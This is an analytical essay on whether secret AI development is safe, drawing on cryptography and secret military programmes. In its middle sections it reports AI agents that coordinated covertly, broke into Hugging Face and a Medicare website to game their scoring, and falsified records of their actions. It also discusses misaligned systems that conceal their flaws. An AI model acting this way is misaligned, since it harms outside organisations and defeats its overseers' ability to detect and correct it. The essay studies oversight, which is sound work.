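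In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype and published a flaw in another part of the system. A check meant to stop users from disabling the officials' access was so short that a computer could get past it by trial and error in under an hour. The panel's report had covered the cipher, which was sound, while Blaze examined whether a user could get around that access. After the government published the cipher in 1998, academics soon broke a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but nobody has published a useful shortcut against the full cipher.

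The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the United States adopted in 1977, is better evidence for secret expertise. IBM designed it with advice from the NSA, and neither would fully explain how they had chosen the tables at its core. Many outsiders suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new kind of attack, differential cryptanalysis, and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained in 1994 that his team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. He said the team kept quiet after talking to the NSA, because the attack would work against many other ciphers.

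So the insiders were about 16 years ahead, but outsiders still found weaknesses in DES. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman argued in 1977 that its key was too short, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in less than three days. The NSA had favoured the short key, so its length may have been a choice rather than a mistake. But in 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published another kind of attack, which the designers don't seem to have prepared for. He and the other critics could work on DES because IBM and the government had published the cipher and kept secret only the reasons for its design.

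The NSA was also thought to employ more mathematicians than any other organisation in the United States, so in this field much of the world's expertise was on the secret side. But nearly all AI experts would be outside a small secret project.

Openness can do little to expose mistakes when nobody has a reason to look for them, as the Heartbleed bug shows. The bug let strangers read parts of a server's memory through OpenSSL, a free program that much of the web uses to encrypt traffic. The developers released the faulty code in March 2012, and professional security researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found the bug independently in the spring of 2014. Anyone could have read the code during those two years, but the project received only about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer.

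Cryptographers can prove a flaw more easily than AI safety researchers can. Someone who claims to have broken a cipher can prove it by reading an encrypted message, and anyone can repeat the test. A reviewer who suspects that an AI system has the wrong goals can rarely offer such clear proof, and a developer who disagrees can carry on, so it matters a lot who gets to judge.

### A few dozen judges

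Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in detail against making judgements in secret in a 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expects the leaders of whichever project first builds AGI to hide it for some months because they will fear a public backlash, rivals racing harder and governments shutting them down. He also thinks fewer people will need to know, because AI will do much of the research. He guesses that three to nine months already pass between a new capability appearing inside a company and the public hearing about it.

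Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for aligning the latest systems and checking whether they had succeeded. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. That group might have to decide whether a well-behaved system is only pretending, or whether to spend time and money rebuilding it so that people can monitor its reasoning, even if that makes it less capable. Kokotajlo compares this to Manhattan Project physicists calculating whether the first bomb test would ignite the atmosphere, but he expects less calculation and more speculation.

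The next part of his argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of alignment failure. Some failures lead the system to try to stop people from noticing and fixing them, and others don't. Developers can find the second kind by using the system and seeing what goes wrong. But once AI is more capable than people and has wide access to a company's computers, a single failure of the first kind could be catastrophic. He expects hurried, mostly automated development to produce at least a few of these. He points out that rockets still blow up in tests, even though rocket engineers have the laws of physics and detailed simulations. AI developers have no comparable theory of how training produces goals, and they can't reliably measure the goals afterwards.

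He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman system that the small group believes is aligned, partly because its members won't want to think they have been taking huge risks.

He estimates that disclosure would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to studying the models, checking the safety case (the written argument that a system is safe enough) and doing alignment research. The same few people would still make the decisions, but they would hear from a wider range of critics. He would still keep the model weights from the public.

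How much the extra people help depends on how well the flaw is hidden. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the flaw lies in a blind spot everyone shares, and each person otherwise has a 20% chance of finding it. Thirty people then miss it 10.1% of the time and three hundred miss it 10.0%, so the extra people help only if they bring new methods. But if the flaw conceals itself, each person's chance of finding it should be lower than 20%. The table shows the chance that everyone misses the flaw, leaving out the blind spot.

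| Each person's chance of finding it | 30 people | 300 people | 30,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 5% | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 97% | 74% | Almost zero |

So the difference between 10 times and 1,000 times, which Kokotajlo leaves open, could decide whether disclosure works. If a system can fool every existing method, extra reviewers won't help until one of them invents a better method, though that is more likely if more people are trying.

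A commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* added that an AI with this kind of flaw would benefit from secrecy, and could use its position as an adviser to steer its developers away from an earlier promise to be open.

Secrecy also stops projects from warning each other. In the 2011 discussion under *Self-improving AGI*, the commenter who brought up cryptography imagined three secret teams, each with an insight that on its own produces an AI that only seems friendly. The commenter thought they would be much more likely to build something that wasn't awful if they combined their insights. For a simpler case, suppose three teams are about to make the same mistake, and each has an independent 50% chance of noticing it. All three avoid it 87.5% of the time if they warn each other, but only 12.5% of the time if they don't.

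### Objections to outside review

Kokotajlo used to think that openness was dangerous because it would intensify the race, but he now thinks rivals race about as hard as they can anyway. A reader who replied to the essay disagreed, arguing that internal test results and employees' comments would show competitors which research directions work and help them raise money. The reader also suggested that companies with good security may be the ones that take safety most seriously, in which case compulsory transparency would move information from careful developers to reckless ones. The reader put the chance that public pressure would make safety spending worse at 2% to 20%, and didn't consider any of these points very strong.

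Two further objections concern the quality of the review. First, outsiders may lack the context to know when a worrying passage in a model's output comes from a test designed to provoke it. Second, staff who spend their days explaining such passages have less time to look for real faults.

Careful insiders may also stop a project after fewer objections than a public process would require. Suppose five people review a system, each with a 20% chance of seeing the flaw, and any of them can stop the project. It goes ahead with the flaw 33% of the time. If fifty people review it but the project stops only when at least ten object, it goes ahead 44% of the time, because as many as nine people can see the flaw without stopping it. This is close to Shulman's argument for a small team.

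A veto also stops safe systems whenever one person misjudges them, so a group under pressure will be tempted to weaken it. If a secret group did this, outsiders would never know. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, critics could object because both the promise and the change were public.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The AI incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about how well insiders notice trouble. The best documented is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability with its usual safeguards switched off, on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. These are the main events, mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August:

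- During May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store, and some reached the internet. An internal team saw examples of both around 26 May.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
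- On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down, fixed what they could and told the maker of the software about the flaw the next day. Testing resumed on 7 July.
- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face.
- On 16 July Hugging Face announced the intrusion. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
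- On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and on 20 July it connected them to the attack. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring software flagged the intrusion. The company reported it to law enforcement and published what it knew within days, without knowing whose model was responsible. Forlini (2026) emphasises in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't know its agents had done it until a week afterwards.

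Each company had part of the evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among its agents' files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. The public announcement probably didn't make the difference, since OpenAI would have contacted Hugging Face anyway. But matching the evidence depended on an outside organisation that had kept records and was willing to talk.

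OpenAI's staff had seen signs of the problem at least three times before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some of the signs and didn't act on others, and OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says that in early July its incident response leaders either didn't know about it or didn't see its importance.

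The simple arithmetic of review leaves this step out, because it counts a flaw as dealt with once anybody finds it. At OpenAI, several people found the problem and the tests went on. More reviewers inside the company might not have helped. A smaller organisation might have, because in a team of thirty the person who saw the messages in May would probably know the person handling the alert in June. This favours small projects, though again it has nothing to do with secrecy.

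### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI then invited two outside non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR tests advanced AI models, and Redwood Research works on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises and wrote the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also corrected the usual explanation, that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. Most of the attack was aimed at learning how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. It isn't clear how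 much of this OpenAI already knew, since its staff were still investigating at the time.

Some agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. More than 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false entries, although all those they found were small experiments and easy to spot. This partly supports Kokotajlo's worry that a system may hide its own faults, but the agents' main target seems to have been the scoring program. In a shorter piece with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

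The visit is also a good test of the objection that outsiders lack context. Wijk and colleagues had trouble understanding the messages, and only on their third visit did they learn that a word they had taken for a project stage was an agent's name. But they were able to interview nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. When they complained after their second visit that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and raised the number of records from about 285 to about 1,300. So outsiders do lack context at first, but a developer that wants their help can supply much of it.

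OpenAI chose the dates and questions, and excluded its safeguards and its own handling of the incident from the investigation. It could also remove any non-public information, though the investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, apart from about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. Wijk and colleagues admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions. The newsletter Platformer points out that OpenAI didn't have to let the researchers in or make this much detail public.

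The investigators also had too much to read. Many of the records run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A record of five million tokens is about 3.75 million words, which would take 250 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If all 1,300 records were that long, thirty people reading full time would need more than five years.

Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents to do much of the reading. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two that had taken part in the attack. It made errors they didn't notice for some time, and it often accepted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case it described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious. They couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them, though they saw no specific sign of this.

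Copies of one AI model share the same blind spots, so a thousand of them are much closer to one reviewer than to a thousand. This would be a severe problem for a small secret project that relied on its own AI for both research and checking, although the project could reduce it by checking with a model from another developer.

### Incidents that came to light later

OpenAI found another intrusion itself, but only after the Hugging Face attack gave it a reason to look. On 19 June, Australian time, one of its agents was researching medical spending when a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, blocked its access to some information. The agent got around the block and read files that weren't public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, according to Information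 Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament to trace what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived.

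| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare website |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion begins | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knows its agents did it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learns of the intrusion | 16 July | 24 September |

In the Medicare case, it took up to 54 days for anyone to find the intrusion and at least another 29 for OpenAI to report it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports OpenAI's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts" between finding the intrusion and reporting it. A strict legal deadline might have removed most of that delay, but it would not have shortened the longer period before anyone found the intrusion. The government's systems also missed it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's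 inquiry will examine why.

Anthropic announced similar incidents on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the company's models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. So at least one breach went undisclosed to the public for about three months or more. Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, which suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records, though the timing could be a coincidence.

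The evidence about Google is much weaker. A Ukrainian news item, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, mentions that Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a security test in May. It doesn't report who noticed or when Google told the companies, and it is too brief to support any conclusion about how Google handles such cases.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst incidents.

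Somebody noticed and reported all of these incidents, so they can't show how many others went unnoticed. The intrusions also had victims outside the company, who could keep their own records and complain. If a model acquires the wrong goals while it stays inside the laboratory, no outsider can notice.

### Faults found before or soon after release

Outside evaluators have also found faults that developers had missed, before an incident exposed them. In 2025 the American and British government testing bodies, CAISI and AISI, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws that could have let an attacker take over systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day. CAISI's staff had combined ordinary software hacking with knowledge of how to mislead AI agents.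 AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

Ordinary users also find mistakes, and a secret project would have expert testers but not these users. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. Some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model because the standard tests and a small trial looked good. Users complained almost immediately, and the company began withdrawing the update within days.

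Sometimes the developer and outside testers both find problems. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic's staff had found that early versions were too willing to follow harmful instructions, and traced this partly to training data they had left out by accident. The company released a later version after further training.

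CAISI, AISI and Apollo all worked under private arrangements, so a developer can get a different point of view without publishing its methods. That weakens the argument that only open development gets outside review. Even a project that hid its existence could bring in a few outside evaluators, but each would be another person who knew about it, and they could do little if the project ignored their advice.

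## Safety inside secret military programmes

A state can give outside reviewers security clearances and show them secret work without telling the public. A small hidden project has no equivalent. Governments have also done secret research on dangerous technology for more than eighty years, so there are accidents and successes to study. Small secret AI projects have almost no comparable record.

### How classification works

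American officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much harm they think its release would do to national security. To see it, a person must pass a background check to get a clearance at that level, and must also have a "need to know", meaning that their job requires the information. Compartmentalisation applies the need-to-know rule strictly by giving each worker only the information required for their own task, which limits what a spy or a careless employee can give away.

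At the Manhattan Project's uranium enrichment site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the chemist Bill Wilcox and his colleagues had to call uranium "Tuballoy" or risk prison, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview* (2006).

Under secrecy rules, workers with a safety concern can discuss it only with others who have the same access, and raising it with anyone else may be a crime. Officials can hide an accident, even from the people it has harmed. The people who understand a hazard may never meet the people who work next to it.

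Suppose a person must know two particular facts to recognise a hazard, and 100 of a project's 1,000 staff know each fact. If the knowledge is spread at random, about ten people know both. If the project keeps the two facts in separate compartments, nobody knows both, and hiring more people for each compartment doesn't help.

### Uranium at Oak Ridge

During the Second World War, scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, knew how neutrons behave in uranium. The staff at Oak Ridge knew where they kept their uranium, but most had no idea what it was for. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman, who was a young physicist at Los Alamos at the time, describes what followed.

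Staff at Oak Ridge kept getting their measurements of uranium-235, the explosive kind, wrong. The physicist Emilio Segrè wanted to visit and find out why, but the Army at first refused. When he did go, he saw workers wheeling around a large tank of uranium solution, and when he asked, they said they would handle the purified material in the same way.

The Army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and had assumed that smaller amounts were safe. But water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium, so a far smaller amount can start a chain reaction in solution. The radiation could kill everybody nearby, though the reaction would not explode like a bomb. According to Feynman, the Army first responded that Segrè should never have told the workers anything, because now they were upset.

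Two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much material could safely come together, and Feynman flew to Oak Ridge with the results. He found the danger was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room, but not another stack on the other side of the wall.

The plant could reduce the danger fairly simply by adding cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons and keeping the boxes further apart. A colonel wanted Feynman to hand over these rules without explaining the physics behind them. Feynman replied that people couldn't follow the rules unless they understood them, and that Los Alamos wouldn't accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless they did. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, had told him to say this about responsibility if Oak Ridge's best technical people weren't at the safety meeting. They were there, but Feynman said it anyway.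 The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

Engineers at Oak Ridge then learned to do the calculations themselves and designed a new plant in which no single stuck valve was supposed to cause a dangerous build-up. When they showed Feynman the blueprints, he couldn't read them. He pointed at a symbol at random, hoping to find out whether it was a valve, and asked what would happen if it got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found a mistake in the design.

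Feynman told this story about thirty years later to entertain an audience, so he may have embellished some details. But the hazard was real. In June 1958, enriched uranium solution collected in a drum at Oak Ridge and started a chain reaction that irradiated eight workers. By then, people at the plant had understood the physics for over a decade. Explaining a hazard doesn't remove it, but people can hardly design a safe plant without knowing what the hazards are.

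Feynman also thought secrecy slowed the work. He took over a group of young soldiers who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos without knowing what the numbers meant. They had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate. They also invented ways to correct errors without restarting a calculation. Telling them about the bomb may not explain all of the speedup, because the previous manager had neglected the group and the new team ran several problems at once. But workers who don't know what the numbers mean seem unlikely to notice when one looks wrong.

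An AI project could easily make the same mistake. The people who train a model may know that it sometimes tries to get around restrictions, while those who run its computers know where their security is weak. Even without formal compartments, OpenAI had a mild version of this problem before the Hugging Face attack, when its incident leaders didn't know or didn't appreciate what other staff had seen.

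### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

The rules were looser inside Los Alamos. Oppenheimer held regular meetings where the scientific staff could discuss the whole project, although General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge, would have preferred more compartmentalization. The laboratory had also recruited a large share of the best physicists in America and Britain, including many refugees from Europe, and a small secret group could not have assembled comparable reviewers.

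In 1942, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen in the air undergo nuclear fusion. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, it would spread and burn the whole atmosphere.

A fusion reaction can spread through hot air only if it releases energy faster than the air loses it, mostly as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the analysis in a secret report in August 1946, and deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. For example, in one version they assumed that nitrogen nuclei reacted whenever they touched.

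Even then, the losses were larger than the gains at every temperature they considered. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, to a minimum where losses were about 1.6 times the gains. Reaching that temperature would have taken a bomb far larger than any they had in mind. In a large enough mass of hot air, the losses would be even larger, because electrons would pass more of their energy to the escaping radiation.

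The report's conclusion was less certain. It said that it was unreasonable to expect a reaction to spread, but that some more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself. It recommended further work because the argument was complex and the measurements were poor. The report also came a year after the first test, Trinity, in July 1945. The wartime reasoning was probably similar, but the report doesn't prove that. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, said in 1991 that they had ruled out the danger before the test. Enrico Fermi's bets on the day of the test about whether the bomb would destroy the world were a joke.

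I count this as a success for secret review, at least technically. The physicists took a strange worry seriously, gave it to people who could do the calculation, leaned towards caution, and reached the right answer.

But the same few people decided how sure they had to be. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, later found no evidence that they had raised this with civilian leaders. If the chance of disaster had been one in a million, the people building the bomb would probably have decided whether to accept it for everyone on Earth.

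Public criticism apparently led to a better public proof of safety than the secret programme had ever given. In 1975 the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley warned in a magazine article that a nuclear explosion might still set the atmosphere alight, and called for new calculations on modern computers. Bethe and others dismissed the warning, but it seems to have prompted a study at Livermore, America's second nuclear weapons laboratory, which appeared in an open physics journal in 1979. The study ruled out a spreading explosion in the air or the sea under any circumstances. Igniting the oceans would require about twenty times as much deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

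Nuclear physicists understood the forces involved well enough to calculate an upper limit on the danger. AI developers can't yet calculate such a limit for the danger from a system's goals, so a secret group of equally good AI researchers would have more disagreements and be less likely to resolve them.

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but the actual yield was 15. It remains the largest American nuclear explosion.

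The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction. About 40% of the bomb's lithium was lithium-6, a good fusion fuel, and the rest was lithium-7. They supposedly treated the lithium-7 as nearly useless, but fast neutrons split it and produced extra fuel. People who study catastrophic risk have used the story to warn that experts' models can leave something out. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about the dangers of particle accelerators, cites it as such a warning.

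The explanation appears to be false. Bates and Chadwick (2024) report in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that Los Alamos reran the calculation with modern programs and found that lithium-7 had contributed little to the explosion. Because this contradicted what everybody had been saying, they asked Livermore for an independent check, which gave a similar result.

Los Alamos had known little about lithium-7. Between March and July 1954, its estimate of how readily the lithium-7 reaction happens rose more than sixfold. But this oversight was not why the bomb was twice as powerful as expected. Bates and Chadwick suspect another error, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure. Few records explain how the designers resolved the discrepancy at the time, and the cause may never be known.

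Bravo is still a good example of experts being badly wrong about a dangerous experiment. It also shows how long people in a secret programme can misunderstand their own mistake. The lithium story appeared in internal Los Alamos documents as well as popular books. Outsiders couldn't test it because the bomb's design was secret. Insiders corrected it seventy years later, with help from a second laboratory that had its own computer programs. A state can afford two competing laboratories, unlike a group of fifty people.

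It's harder to say what openness would have changed before the test. Bates and Chadwick point out that by 1954, published work on lithium-7 was good enough that physicists should have expected the reaction to produce fuel. But if the fatal error was in the secret equations, only people with access to them could have found it.

The size of the explosion was only one of the problems. The task force went ahead even though it had learned the night before that the winds were becoming less favourable. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. Ten days later the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that some islanders had been exposed, that none had burns and that all were well, but many of them soon developed burns.

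The commission could control what its own staff said, but it could not keep the news about a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, from getting out. Its 23 crew members came home ill in mid-March, and one of them died that September. A Japanese newspaper published the story, and the outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

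### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union kept an accident quiet for much longer. In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. They had a strong reason to lie, because the laboratory was part of a secret programme that broke the treaty banning biological weapons, which the Soviet Union had joined.

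American intelligence suspected the laboratory from the start but couldn't prove it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who investigated the case for years, at first found the official account plausible. Soviet doctors presented it in the United States in 1988 with what looked like supporting evidence.

In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak, and Meselson and colleagues were able to visit. They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died, and published their results in *Science* in 1994. Their map of where the patients had been in the daytime placed most of them in a narrow strip from the laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Animals had died further along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April, which fits a single release on that day.

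Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, helped the investigators. The KGB had confiscated hospital records, but the pathologists had hidden notes and tissue samples from the autopsies, which showed that victims had breathed in the spores.

How the spores got out is less certain. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and did not record its removal in the logbook, so the next shift started the machinery without one. He wasn't there and learned of it afterwards.

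Secrecy probably made the accident deadlier. Antibiotics work best against inhaled anthrax if patients take them early, and some people became ill weeks after the release. If the laboratory had warned the city at once, doctors could have treated everyone downwind as a precaution. Instead, doctors had to work out for themselves what was killing their patients, while officials told them to look for bad meat.

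The Soviet cover-up lasted thirteen years, whereas the Americans lost control of the Bravo story in about two weeks. Both programmes were highly secret, but some of Bravo's victims lived in a country with a free press, while the Soviet state controlled the hospitals, the newspapers and the police. An AI accident inside a military data centre might leave no victims outside it.

### Why American naval reactors have been safe

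Secret military work can also be very safe. The US Navy has used nuclear reactors since the submarine *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. Its reactors have run for a combined total of more than 7,000 years, and the Navy reports no reactor accident and no release of radiation that significantly harmed people or the environment. The Navy publishes that record itself, but a serious accident would be hard to hide, because the ships visit foreign ports and thousands of former crew members are now civilians.

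Two American nuclear submarines have sunk, *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968, killing everyone aboard. The Navy doesn't attribute either loss to a reactor accident. *Thresher*'s reactor probably shut down after a leak elsewhere, which left the crew without the power to surface.

Secrecy can't explain the good record, because Soviet naval reactors were at least as secret and much more dangerous. The submarine K-19 lost its reactor cooling in 1961, and eight of the men who improvised a repair died of radiation sickness within weeks. In 1985 a reactor exploded during refuelling near Vladivostok and killed ten people.

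Hyman Rickover, the admiral who founded the American programme and ran it for over thirty years, had a lot to do with the difference. These seem to be the practices that mattered most:

- One office was responsible for a reactor from its design to its disposal, so nobody could blame a fault on the previous department.
- Rickover interviewed every officer who wanted to join, and officers had to show that they understood the physics of the plant as well as its procedures.
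- Inspectors at shipyards reported directly to his headquarters, as well as to nobody whose schedule they might delay.
- Captains had to write to him regularly about problems, including small ones.
- The director has usually served for eight years under rules adopted in 1982, longer than most officers stay in a post, and answers to both the Navy and the Energy Department.

The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 held up the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme as an example to NASA. It praised the programme's managers for asking for dissenting opinions and bad news, and for having to examine a proposal critically themselves if nobody disagreed with it. The programme also sends new reactor designs to the civilian nuclear regulator for review by people who have security clearances but don't work for the Navy.

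A small secret project could copy most of these practices, but it would be harder to copy the conditions the Navy worked under. Naval reactors use physics that engineers understood well by the 1950s, and the designs improved gradually over many similar ships. Small faults usually show up before large ones. Developers of the first superintelligence may get much less practice, and a team in a race may not want a captain's letter about every small fault. The Navy also had a practical reason for caution, because one bad accident could have closed foreign ports to its ships.

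### How armed forces get AI in 2026

So far, armed forces have mostly obtained advanced AI from companies. In June and July 2025 the US defence department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each, first to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, Google and xAI. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a service that started with Google's Gemini and was meant for about three million staff. Under a strategy issued in January 2026, officials were to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release and write contracts that allow any lawful use.

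Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for suppliers with links to foreign adversaries. Anthropic went to court, and OpenAI reached an agreement to supply models for classified networks. The episode suggests that a developer with safety conditions can lose a military customer to a competitor within days, though OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits.

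The department's 2023 directive requires realistic tests and senior approval for autonomous weapons, and requires that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. But in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth roughly halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing of major weapons. A 30-day target also leaves little time to test a general-purpose model, which people may use for anything from summarising emails to choosing targets.

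Some tests, however, can only be done in secret. The agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons has tested Anthropic's models since 2024 to see whether they reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. Only people who know nuclear secrets can tell whether an answer is both correct and dangerous, and they can't publish their questions. Neither an open project nor a small secret one could run such tests without the state's help.

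Laws on AI tend to exclude military work. The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company makes them. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and the laws of war still apply to these systems. If a police force later uses such a system, even temporarily, the Act covers that use. The Act also covers a general model that a company sells to both civilians and an army.

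The exemption would therefore matter much more if a state built its own advanced AI for defence alone. The state wouldn't have to meet the Act's risk management requirements or report serious incidents under it, so outsiders would have to rely on the military's own rules and whatever oversight the country's parliament provides.

### Proposals for a state project

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which the White House also compared to the Manhattan Project, but the Energy Department runs it to speed up scientific research with AI. The strongest publicly known U.S. models still come from competing companies.

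To set up a state project, the government could hire researchers and build its own laboratory, merge the leading companies' work, or put security officials inside one company and become its main customer. Building a laboratory would take the longest, since the experienced people and the computers are mostly elsewhere. Supporters say that a single national project could protect its model weights better and would end competition between American companies. With no domestic rival close behind, it might have more time for safety work. But nobody else in the country would have a comparable system to check its results.

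Less is known about Chinese plans. China's armed forces talk about "intelligentised" warfare and buy AI from private companies and universities as well as state arms makers. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama model for military intelligence work. This suggests an interest in useful military tools, but it isn't evidence of a secret project to build superintelligence.

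Rendall and colleagues conclude that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme would be a response to a race that hasn't properly started. The lack of public evidence of a race is weak reassurance, though, because a well-kept secret project would look much the same from outside as no project.

### Compared with a small secret group

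A military programme and a small secret group both hide their work, but they differ in most other respects that affect safety.

| | Military programme | Small secret group |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Thousands, including cleared outside experts | Ten to a few hundred people, often with similar views |
| Oversight | Officials and some legislators, if the programme tells them | Its own members and perhaps a funder |
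| Aims | Advantage over other states | Whatever its founders choose, often safety |
| Response abroad | Suspicion and probably a rival programme | Little, unless someone finds out about it |

The advantage in staff may be smaller for AI than for the bomb. Fermi, Bethe, Segrè and Teller, who all worked on the bomb, had come to America as adults. Today an American clearance normally requires citizenship, and many researchers in American AI laboratories are foreign. Others would refuse military work. A state could make exceptions, as it did in the 1940s, but each would add to the security officers' worries.

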